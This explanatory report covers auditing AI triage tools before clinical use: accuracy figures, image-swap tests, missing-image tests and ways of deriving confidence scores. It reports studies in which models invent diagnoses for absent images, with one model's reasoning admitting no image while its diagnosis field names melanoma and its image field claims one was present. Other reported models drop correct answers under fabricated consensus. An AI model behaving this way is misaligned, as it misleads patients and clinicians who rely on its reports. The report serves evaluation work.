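# Auditing AI triage tools before clinical use: calibration, abstention and confident errors

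## What AI triage tools do and how they are tested

Triage is the sorting of patients or scans by how urgently they need attention. A nurse does it at the entrance of an emergency department, and a radiologist does it when choosing which scan to open next. AI triage tools are software that does part of this sorting or suggests an order to the person doing it. A tool under-triages when it rates a case as less urgent than it is, so that someone with a perforated bowel waits behind people who could have waited. It can also over-triage, rating a case as more urgent than it is. This usually does little harm to the patient concerned, but other patients wait longer, and staff who get many false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

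### Where the sorting happens

The best-documented tools reorder a radiology worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist. Emergency scans are typically read in order of arrival, according to Aidoc (2026), an Israeli maker of radiology software. A triage tool checks each new scan for a fixed list of findings and flags it if one may be present. AuntMinnie's *a2z Radiology AI nabs U.S. FDA clearance for CT device* describes one that looks for seven urgent conditions on computed tomography (CT) scans of the abdomen and pelvis and moves suspected emergencies to the top of the list within minutes.

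The clearance documents that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) released for Aidoc's abdominal CT tool describe software that runs alongside the normal reading of scans. When the software suspects a finding, it sends the radiologist a notification and a compressed greyscale preview, captioned as not for diagnostic use. The notification arrives after 45 seconds on average, including the time taken to send the scan to a remote server and analyse it there. The software does not remove any scans from the queue or move them down it.

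A scan that the software misses formally keeps its place in the queue, but radiologists who open the flagged scans first will reach it later than they otherwise would have. The same is true of a scan that shows an emergency outside the fixed list, because the tool can't flag it, however serious it is.

In an emergency department, the tool sorts patients, often before anyone has ordered a scan. Many departments use a five-level scale such as the Emergency Severity Index, on which level 1 patients need immediate life-saving treatment and level 5 patients can wait longest. The tool proposes a level based on the patient's complaint, vital signs and perhaps a nurse's note or a photograph. The nurse, who also sees the patient, can overrule the proposal.

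Symptom checkers and chatbots do similar sorting for people at home. Users describe their symptoms, sometimes with a picture of a rash or a wound, and the software advises calling an ambulance, seeing a doctor or staying at home. No clinician checks the advice before the user acts on it, so a patient who follows wrong advice to stay at home may never see one. With scans, a radiologist eventually reads even those the software failed to flag.

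### From an image and a question to an answer

The older kind of imaging software is an image classifier. It takes an image and returns a number for each label on a fixed list, such as 0.83 for pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse). It can't take questions or write text, and developers must retrain it to add a label.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together and answers in text or scores. Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models*, reserve the term for models that merge picture and words into a single representation, which excludes a classifier bolted onto a chatbot. One common design joins an image encoder to a ready-made large language model, and it works roughly like this:

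1. The image encoder divides the scan into small patches and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the patch contains.
2. A connecting layer converts these embeddings into the form that the language model uses for words.
3. The software splits the question, say "Does this X-ray show a pneumothorax?", into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns those into embeddings too. Picture and question now form one sequence.
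4. The language model processes the whole sequence and computes a probability for every token that could come next.
5. The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

The language model in this design supplies general knowledge from its earlier training on text, so few research teams build their own. Developers then fine-tune the combined model on examples of instructions, images and desired answers.

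Other designs exist, and Thirunavukarasu and colleagues stress that they overlap. A contrastive VLM learns to place matching pictures and captions close together in the same numerical space. Given a scan and two captions, "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax", it can compare how close each caption lies to the scan, and its output is a pair of scores. Another method hides parts of an image or caption and trains the model to fill them in. Developers used this method to train RETFound, a model for eye images that works without text and can be adapted to classify disease.

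RETFound is a foundation model, meaning a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A foundation model does not have to involve language. The FDA papers on Aidoc's CT tool describe a locked algorithm (one that does not change in use) fine-tuned from a foundation model. The tool outputs a flag for each suspected finding, so for a hospital it behaves like a classifier with many labels. A buyer who reads "built on a foundation model" in a brochure therefore still has to ask whether the product writes text or only returns scores.

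Whether a tool is a classifier or a generative vision-language model (VLM) changes how to test it. A classifier applies the same implicit question to every case and outputs a score each time. A generative VLM writes its answer as text, which may change if the user rephrases the question and can mention findings nobody asked about. The text has no score unless someone extracts one.

### The basic test statistics

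For example, Aidoc tested its software for diverticulitis (inflammation of pouches in the bowel wall) on 280 scans. Three senior radiologists judged that 146 showed the condition and 134 did not. Based on the percentages in the FDA papers, the software must have flagged 144 of the 146 and wrongly flagged 2 of the 134.

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the tool flags, here 144 of 146, or 98.6%. The cases it misses are under-triaged. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the tool does not flag, here 132 of 134, or 98.5%. The cases it wrongly flags are over-triaged.

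Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the condition, 52% in this test set. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the condition, and the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged cases that do not. Both depend on prevalence, so the values from a test set in which about half the scans are positive do not carry over to a hospital where few are. Aidoc assessed predictive values in its study, but the FDA papers contain no figures for them.

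The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that the tool scores a randomly chosen case with the condition higher than a randomly chosen case without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Aidoc's tool reached 0.999 for diverticulitis.

The developer sets a threshold, the score above which the tool raises a flag. Lowering the threshold increases sensitivity, because the tool catches more true cases, but reduces specificity, because it also produces more false alarms. AUROC measures how well the tool ranks cases, so it does not depend on the threshold.

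### Products and their makers' figures in late 2026

The FDA cleared Aidoc's abdominal CT triage tool on 7 January 2026, which legally means it found the tool substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The tool covers eleven findings, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction, pelvic fracture and injuries to the spleen, liver and kidney. Aidoc tested the tool itself, using stored scans from six US sites. It used 280 scans for each finding, about half of them positive, but the whole study included only 1,769 different scans, so many were used for more than one finding. The test scans differed from the training scans "in time or center", so they could include later scans from a hospital that had also supplied training data.

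AUROC ranged from 0.974 for small bowel obstruction to 1.00, after rounding, for spleen injury. Sensitivity was lowest for obstructive kidney stones, at 94%, and specificity was lowest for abscesses, at 95.7%. All of these results exceeded the goals Aidoc had set beforehand, which were an AUROC above 0.95 and 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. The estimates are somewhat imprecise because each finding had only about 140 positive scans. For kidney stones, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 88.9% to 97.2%.

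In its January press release, Aidoc summarized all this as an average sensitivity of 97% ("up to" 98.5%) and an average specificity of 98% ("up to" 99.7%). According to an earlier release (Aidoc, 2025), the higher numbers come from two different settings of the tool, one that maximizes sensitivity and one that maximizes specificity. The FDA papers list results for each setting, and averaging them over the eleven findings shows how much of one measure a hospital gives up to get the higher number for the other.

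| Setting | Mean sensitivity | Mean specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 97.1% | 97.6% |
| Most sensitive | 98.5% | 92.8% |
| Most specific | 92.1% | 99.7% |

A hospital cannot get both "up to" figures at once. Moving from the default to the most sensitive setting roughly halves the misses and triples the false alarms. For small bowel obstruction, however, the supposedly most sensitive setting is slightly less sensitive than the default (94.8% against 95.5%). Aidoc also claims about ten times fewer false alerts than the best single-condition products. The FDA papers don't support that claim, because they compare the tool with an earlier Aidoc product on speed of notification and don't compare false alerts at all.

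In November 2026, the FDA cleared a2z-Omni-Triage, made by a younger company, a2z Radiology AI. Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*, lists the findings it flags, including bowel perforation, pneumothorax, several kinds of pelvic fracture and large aortic aneurysms, but gives no accuracy figures. It is the company's third cleared triage device. Together the three cover 26 findings, according to a2z Radiology AI and DeepHealth's *DeepHealth to Offer a2z Radiology AI's Report Drafting in Europe* (2026). SimonMed, a chain of more than 180 US imaging centres, announced on 1 December that it was using a2z's triage on live CT scans and would extend it to all its CT sites.

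Triage determines when someone opens a scan, while detection helps them read it once it is open. DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which the FDA cleared in September 2026, does detection. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes it as software built on a foundation model that detects and locates four categories of abnormality while a radiologist interprets the image. One product can do both to different extents. AZmed (2026) says that its AZchest software detects five findings on chest X-rays and provides triage for two of them, pneumothorax and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung).

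Several other products have only a Breakthrough Device designation, which the FDA grants to promising technologies to speed up their review. A company may not market a device based on the designation alone. Hall (2026) reported in September, in *FDA Issues Breakthrough Device Designation for AI CXR Triage Software*, that Aidoc's chest X-ray triage software had received the designation. The imaging company Harrison.ai states in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that 16% of designated devices have ever received marketing authorization.

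Of the publicly known generative VLMs, Cognita's chest X-ray model is the furthest along, having received a designation in March 2026. In November, its parent company still called Cognita's models investigational in Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study*. The models draft reports for radiologists to edit and sign, and do not reorder the worklist. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues wrote in June that VLMs were not yet in wide use in healthcare. That fits the regulatory record better than the volume of work, since Cognita's models had drafted reports for nearly 8 million exams under a research protocol by 22 October, according to Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports*.

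Mosaic's performance claims differ in type from Aidoc's. The company ran its models on 237,905 exams that radiologists had already read without AI. Panels of radiologists then reviewed a sample of the cases in which the models' draft, the original report or both contained a finding, without knowing which source had reported the finding. Across 50 conditions, the models contributed about 40% more confirmed findings on average. This figure is not a sensitivity, because the panels did not review cases in which neither source reported a finding, so the count excludes findings that both missed.

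As of the start of December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have cleared any generative VLM as a triage tool, but this is based on company announcements and trade news, so buyers should check the FDA's database. The closest product, a2z-Drafter from a2z Radiology AI, is certified in the EU but not cleared by the FDA. It supports triage, detection and report drafting for 182 CT findings. The company describes its output as a structured list with a priority category for each finding, and does not call the product a generative VLM.

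There is no settled way to test a model that writes whole reports. The FDA awarded Cognita Imaging a $1.29 million contract, starting in June 2026, to find out whether several language models acting as a jury can grade such reports across about a million exams, with radiologists reviewing the important disagreements. Akshay Chaudhari, the Cognita co-founder who leads the work, argues that a few hundred cases may show whether a model works in a narrow setting but cannot reveal every way it fails. Aidoc's test used 280 scans per finding, which is in that range.

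An audit before clinical use starts by identifying what the tool's accuracy figures leave out. The auditor then establishes how the tool produces its confidence score, a number meant to estimate how likely an answer is to be right, and tests its calibration. About 90% of the answers given at 90% confidence should be correct. Next, the auditor tests abstention, in which the tool passes a case to a person instead of deciding it, and measures how many cases the tool keeps and how often it is wrong on those. The auditor repeats the tests with different patients, scanners and wordings of the question, then searches for confident errors, which are wrong answers given with too much confidence to trigger abstention, and observes what clinicians do with them. The remaining practical questions are who should run the audit, what regulators already require, and how a hospital can make a satisfactory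 result a condition of purchase.

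## What an accuracy figure leaves out

Accuracy is the share of cases that a tool gets right. A missed emergency lowers it by the same amount as a false alarm. When urgent cases are rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on how the tool handles non-urgent ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 500 show something urgent. These numbers are invented. A triage tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would sort the X-rays as follows:

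| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The tool is right about 9,475 X-rays (450 + 9,025), so its accuracy is 94.75%. Software that never flagged anything would be right about all 9,500 non-urgent X-rays and reach 95%. A hospital that compared the two on accuracy alone would choose the second, even though it would miss every urgent X-ray.

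The positive predictive value is 450 out of 925, or 48.6%, so slightly less than half of the flagged scans are urgent. On a test set in which half the scans are urgent, as in Aidoc's study of its CT tool, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a value of 94.7%.

Accuracy also doesn't show how many of the tool's 525 errors were missed urgent X-rays and how many were false alarms. A tool that missed 5 urgent X-rays and raised 520 false alarms would have the same accuracy as one that missed all 500 and raised 25 false alarms. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, distinguishes such tools better. It is 92.5% for the tool in the table and 50% for software that gives every case the same answer.

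Even the full table doesn't show which 50 patients the tool missed. If ten of the 500 urgent X-rays showed a tension pneumothorax (trapped air that presses on the heart and can kill quickly), the tool could miss all ten and still have 90% sensitivity.

### Failures at the extremes

This happened in a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Ramaswamy (2026) reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in Nature Medicine. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the study the first independent safety evaluation of the tool.

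The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added data such as vital signs and laboratory results. They ran each of the resulting 60 text vignettes in 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and gender, whether someone close to the patient played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This produced 960 responses. The prompt required the tool to choose one of four levels, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately, without asking questions.

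Three physicians had set the correct levels using clinical guidelines. For half the vignettes they settled on a single level, and for the other half they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. Counting every acceptable answer as right, ChatGPT Health was right about 81% of the time. The results for the vignettes with a single correct level look very different:

| Correct level | Responses | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
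|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

TechBriefly (2026) reported that ChatGPT Health failed "in more than half of serious medical cases", a figure based on 64 responses to emergencies involving only two conditions, acute asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. In all 128 responses to the added cases, ChatGPT Health recommended going to the emergency department. Across all six conditions, it under-triaged 33 of 192 responses, or 17%, although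 the extra test took place more than two weeks later and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

The study therefore does not give a general miss rate for emergencies, but it shows one way the tool fails. In the asthma case, the patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The tool's explanations mentioned slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early warning sign, but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Ramaswamy concludes that the tool recognizes classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is progressing.

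The remarks that played down symptoms mattered only in borderline cases. In vignettes with two acceptable levels, the recommendation differed from the baseline in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% of those without (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care, but only 3 of the 480 responses to these vignettes fell below the lowest acceptable level. The remarks had no significant effect on under-triage in vignettes with one correct level.

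A response can also give the right triage level but fail in another way. ChatGPT Health can display a banner that links to a suicide crisis line. For one suicidal patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette included only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results. The triage level was the same in both versions, so an accuracy figure would not reflect the difference.

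The tool also had to state its confidence as a percentage, which averaged 79.3% when the triage level was right and 76.1% when it was wrong. The association between confidence and accuracy disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between vignettes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of the chatbots' confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies they under-triaged.

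OpenAI says it does not intend ChatGPT Health for diagnosis or treatment. Ramaswamy answers that people use such tools for triage anyway. A more technical objection concerns the test format. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six models, but not ChatGPT Health itself, on the baseline variant of each of the 60 vignettes, changing the wording of the case and the form of the answer.

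| Format | Acceptable level, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient-style message, answer as a letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient-style message, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |

Overall accuracy changed by less than six points between these formats, while emergency under-triage tripled. Part of that increase comes from the scoring. Every free answer counted as under-triage had recommended same-day care, which falls between "24–48 hours" and "emergency department now" on the four-level scale. Many free answers also told patients to seek emergency care if a further check or symptom was concerning, and a single-message test cannot follow that up.

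Ramaswamy argued that real performance was unlikely to be better than the study's, because real patients give messier information. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that a chatbot can ask real patients questions. Neither study tested such conversations, so it remains unknown whether performance in ordinary use would be better or worse than the study's.

### Real patients and pooled results

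In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) tested seven general-purpose language models on the records of 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, rather than on vignettes, which describe invented patients in orderly language. They gave each model the patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs, then compared the Emergency Severity Index level it proposed with the one a physician had assigned at the time.

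The measure of agreement was weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. DeepSeek v3.1 had the highest value, 0.467, and GPT-5 Instant the lowest, 0.176. The models also had to choose a department for each patient. Claude Sonnet 4 did this best overall, but its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and has a maximum of 1, was 0.872 for ophthalmology and only 0.185 for the Shock Room, a category based on severity rather than a part of the body.

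The researchers excluded outputs that did not fit the required format, which removed 2.1% of cases for GPT-5 Thinking and 9.6% for DeepSeek, the model with the highest agreement on urgency. In live use, those patients would still need a triage level. The researchers also used the physicians' levels as the standard and did not follow up the patients, so some disagreements may be the physician's error. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

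Many studies of triage software report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC does not depend on how common urgent cases are, so a do-nothing tool cannot score well just because urgent cases are rare. Ashour and El-Banna's 2026 meta-analysis in the Journal of Medical Internet Research covered 27 studies of triage that used AI, other digital tools or remote assessment. Four studies of adult emergency patients could be pooled for the outcome of critical care or deterioration, giving an AUROC of 0.874. Results differed considerably between studies. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new, similar study would probably fall, runs from 0.803 to 0.922.

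The prediction studies were weakest in model analysis, calibration reporting and external validation, which means testing on patients from somewhere other than where the developers got their data. Ashour and El-Banna conclude that AUROC alone does not show that a tool is better than ordinary triage at the thresholds clinicians would use, or that patients fare better. Their scenario model, which assumes prevalence and thresholds, projects 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 emergency visits. No hospital has observed these changes.

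### Right answers without the image

A tool that takes scans as input can also give the right answer without using them. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) explains how a model could learn to do this. If certain question wordings in a chest X-ray training set almost always come with the answer "yes", the model can learn to respond to the wording without locating the finding in the image.

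Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested whether models relied on the image by changing it and keeping the question fixed. They used 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of which asked whether a chest X-ray showed a named finding. They tested eight systems. Five were vision-language models, and two were language models that received only the question. The eighth, based on an image encoder called RAD-DINO, received only the image and returned a yes or no for each finding.

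The central test replaces the X-ray with another patient's, in two ways:

- In a same-label swap, the new X-ray has the same correct answer. If the old one showed fluid around the lung, so does the new one. A system that reads the image should keep its answer.
- In an opposite-label swap, the correct answer is reversed. A system that reads the image should change its answer.

The researchers applied both swaps to questions the system had originally answered correctly. MedGemma-1.5-4B, a medical vision-language model, changed 53.5% of its answers after an opposite-label swap and 23.9% after a same-label swap. The difference, 29.6 points, measures how much its answers depend on the finding in the image. A system that always gave the same answer would score 0, and a perfect reader would score 100.

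| System | Input | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy, questions that need the image | Answers changed, same-label swap | Answers changed, opposite-label swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | Image | 72.2%* | 66.0%* | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Both | 68.8% | 63.4% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Both | 65.0% | 61.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Both | 58.2% | 57.4% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
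| MedGemma-27B-text | Question | 55.3% | 53.0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Both | 47.9% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Both | 46.6% | 48.9% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Question | 40.7% | 43.3% | 0% | 0% |

*RAD-DINO answered only the questions about whether a finding was present.

MedGemma-27B-text scored higher than two of the five vision-language models without receiving any X-rays. One of the two, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question. The other, Mistral-Small-4-119B, changed its answers about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it was reversed.

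Three VLMs used the image only in part. When each image was swapped for one with the opposite label, the models kept about half of their originally correct answers, even though those answers were now wrong. If a hospital's software sent them the wrong patient's X-ray, many of their answers would stay the same.

A model's possible score without the image depends on the question set. In one block of 452 questions, the finding was always present, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. MedGemma-27B-text, a text-only model, scored 91.8% on that block, higher than every VLM that used the image. On the questions that need the image, Gemma-4-26B beat the text-only model by 10.4 points in balanced accuracy. In a separate comparison on 200 balanced cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

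The researchers also blacked out the area where a radiologist had marked the finding. This changed 17.5% to 33.5% of the correct answers of the three image-using VLMs, compared with 9.6% to 15.3% when a box of the same size covered a comparable position elsewhere. The effect varied by finding, and for atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung) Gemma-4-26B was the only image-using system to change any answers. RAD-DINO was the most accurate system but changed only 6.3% of its answers overall, so a low figure on this test does not prove that a tool ignores the image. The tool may draw on features spread across the whole X-ray.

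Masking the finding changed fewer answers on anteroposterior X-rays than on posteroanterior ones (21.0% versus 72.1% for Gemma-4-26B), though the comparison does not adjust for the different mix of findings in the two groups. In an earlier version of the paper, Lotfinia and colleagues note that staff take anteroposterior X-rays with portable machines on sicker patients, the group for whom triage matters most. That version also included GPT-5, which used the image, but the current one covers only models with openly available weights.

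### When no image arrives

Removing the image is the easiest test to run, but its results are harder to interpret. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three image-using VLMs answered "no" whenever they gave an answer about a finding, so those answers still counted as correct wherever the right answer had been "no". Gemma-4-26B often declined to answer, as a hospital would want. RAD-DINO could not decline, and when given the cat photograph it reported the finding as present for 84% of the questions.

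Images go missing in practice when a retrieval fails or a record reaches the model without its scan. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) simulated this with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Vohra told the models that one image was attached when there was none, and asked for a diagnosis of a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a skin mole. The prompts included either no information about the patient or one of 12 combinations of age, sex and race. Vohra ran each version 100 times per model, for 11,700 calls in all.

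GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for every combination. It made a diagnosis from the missing chest X-ray in 11% of runs when the prompt didn't describe the patient. When it did, the average rate was 64% for Black patients, 55% for white patients and 34% for patients described as brown. The most common diagnosis for young Black patients was sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. Claude refused in most cases, but it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 runs when a 65-year-old white man asked about a "skin mole". When Vohra changed this to "skin lesion", Claude refused every time. Gemini rarely invented a diagnosis.

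Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis in Black Americans, so Vohra cannot tell whether the models reproduced bias or real disease rates. Either way, the models made diagnoses without an image. The prompt mentioned an attachment that did not exist, which made this error more likely, so the error rates do not estimate how often it would happen in a hospital.

The models filled in a form with separate fields for the diagnosis and the reasoning. The most useful result for an auditor is that in 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma runs, the reasoning acknowledged that the image was missing, but the diagnosis field still named a disease. A person reading the reasoning would probably take this as a refusal, but triage software that reads only the diagnosis field would receive a suspected melanoma. The form also had a field for whether an image was present, and Claude marked it "true"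 in all 100 runs.

Challenging the model's answer does not reveal the problem either. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) reports a test on 60 questions from an Italian state examination, run with either the real medical image or a blank one. A made-up consensus against the model's answer overturned 94.4% of answers with the real image and 98.1% with the blank one. Vague expressions of doubt overturned 62.5% and 51.8% respectively, so in that case the model, if anything, kept its answer slightly more often without the image.

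### What an auditor should run

The results above suggest five checks for a triage tool that reads images:

1. **Full counts.** Obtain the number of correct and incorrect results for each urgency level and each condition, the number of different patients behind them, and the number of cases without a valid output. Recalculate the predictive values for the hospital's own share of urgent cases, and compare the tool with software that always gives the same answer.
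2. **A text-only comparison.** For a tool that takes text, give the same questions and patient details to a language model without the image. If it scores nearly as well as the tool, the test set is unsuitable for showing that the tool reads scans.
3. **Image swaps.** Run both same-label and opposite-label swaps, and report the results for each finding. As a minimum, the tool's answers should follow the swapped image more often than chance would explain.
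4. **Masking.** Cover the area that a radiologist has marked, then an area of the same size elsewhere. Use the result to interpret the swaps, since a tool can read an image without relying on one small area.
5. **Missing and unusable images.** Send no image, a blank image, random noise and an unrelated photograph. The tool should decline each time. Check every field that other software will read, and repeat the test with different patient descriptions and different words for the same body part or finding.

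The swaps, masks and unusable images also work for a classifier that returns only scores, because the auditor can check whether its flags change. Results for one model do not carry over to another, as the differences between Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini show. The auditor therefore has to test the version the hospital will use.

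## How a confidence score is obtained from a vision-language model

The text that a generative VLM writes comes without a confidence score, so someone has to derive one from the model before it can be tested. The five main ways to do this differ in how much compute and access to the model they need, and in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure that separation with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one.

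### Token probabilities

The cheapest confidence score comes directly from the probabilities that the model computes for each possible next token. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, did this for yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays:

1. The software gives the model the X-ray and the question, then reads the raw scores (logits) for "Yes" and "No" as the first token of the answer.
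2. It subtracts the "No" score from the "Yes" score and converts the difference d into a probability of "Yes", p = 1 / (1 + e^−d). A difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88.
3. It calculates the entropy, H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 0.69 when the two are equally likely. For p = 0.88 it is 0.37.

The method needs only one run of the model, but the software must be able to read the logits. On 861 questions from a collection of X-rays not used in training, a fine-tuned MedGemma-4B was right 91% of the time, and its entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.86. Ten runs with small parts of the network randomly switched off did no better, and averaging five separately trained versions did worse (AUROC 0.75). The same entropy also predicted which answers would change when someone reworded the question (AUROC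 0.82). Sadanandan and Behzadan note that both kinds of failure tend to occur when the two logits are close together.

An answer of several words has a probability distribution for each token, so the software has to combine them into one score, for example by taking the average or highest entropy. The score also depends on the temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible tokens. Developers commonly set it low to keep answers stable, but this puts nearly all the probability on one token and makes the entropy uninformative. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, compared methods on 12 open VLMs using general, non-medical questions. For short answers, the AUROC of the highest token entropy rose from 0.62 to 0.75 when they measured the entropy in a second run at a higher temperature,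 while the user still received the answer from the first run.

### Stated confidence

A user can also prompt the model to write a confidence rating after its answer, such as "Confidence: 8" on a scale from 1 to 10. This adds only a few tokens and works with any model that returns text. However, the rating is generated text and need not match the model's internal probabilities. In tests by Seifi and colleagues, 80.7% of the readable ratings were the maximum, whether the answer was right or wrong, and 9.6% of responses contained no rating that the software could read. Both problems persisted in larger models.

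*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini on 318 cases with photographs that patients had taken of their own skin. The models gave up to three diagnoses per case, each with a confidence from 1 to 5. Mean confidence in the first diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.5. The models' confidence correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.18) with that of the dermatologists who had reviewed the same photographs. A clinic that referred patients whenever the model reported low confidence would therefore miss most of the cases that dermatologists found difficult.

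Higher ratings did go with more frequent agreement with the dermatologists when Dolphin and Knowles pooled all three diagnoses. But mean confidence over all diagnoses was 3.0 to 3.2, so most of the low ratings must belong to second and third guesses. The pooled result mainly shows that the models rank their own guesses sensibly within a case, which doesn't help a triage tool decide between cases. The study also had no confirmed diagnoses and measured agreement with dermatologists, who often disagreed with each other.

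*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) attributes inflated confidence to training that teaches models to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, though this training also raises accuracy. It reports that token probabilities in medical models are inflated too.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

In a third method, the software shows the model the image, the question and the model's own answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. It then divides the probability of "true" by the sum of the probabilities of the two options. If "true" has a probability of 0.6 and "false" 0.2, the score, known as P(true), is 0.75. This method requires one additional run of the model and access to token probabilities.

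For models that return only text, *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) describes a prompt that attributes the answer to "an assistant" and asks for the chance, from 0 to 100, that it is correct. When the software can't read the reply, it records 0.5. An auditor should count these cases separately, because they otherwise look like cases in which the model gave a 50% chance.

In the comparison by Seifi and colleagues, P(true) was the only method whose AUROC clearly improved with model size. It rose from 0.66 for models with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 0.75 for those with 26 to 72 billion.

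### Agreement across repeated answers

The fourth method asks the same question several times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary, and measures how much they disagree. For example, a model asked ten times for the main finding on a chest X-ray might answer "pneumothorax" in some runs and "collapsed lung with air around it" in others. These mean the same thing, so the software groups answers by meaning before measuring disagreement. A second language model can do the grouping by checking whether two answers imply each other.

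| Meaning | Answers | Share (p) | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 7 | 0.7 | 0.250 |
| Pleural effusion | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| No abnormality | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.802 |

Semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, SE = −Σ p ln p, summed over the groups. It is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning. A simpler measure, sample consistency, is 1 minus the share of the largest group, or 0.3 here. If the three minority answers had all been "pleural effusion", sample consistency would still be 0.3, but the entropy would fall to 0.61.

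The grouping affects the score as well. If the hospital treats only pneumothorax as urgent, seven of the ten answers count as "urgent" and three as "not urgent", and the entropy is again 0.61. Auditors should therefore calculate entropy on urgency levels as well as on diagnoses. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an entropy of 0 under either grouping.

The method needs only text, but it takes ten runs besides the one that produces the answer, plus comparisons by the second model. It also works poorly when answers have little room to vary. On two multiple-choice question sets, Seifi and colleagues found that ten samples fell into only 1.4 and 2.3 groups on average, compared with more than five for open-ended answers.

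### Probes on internal states

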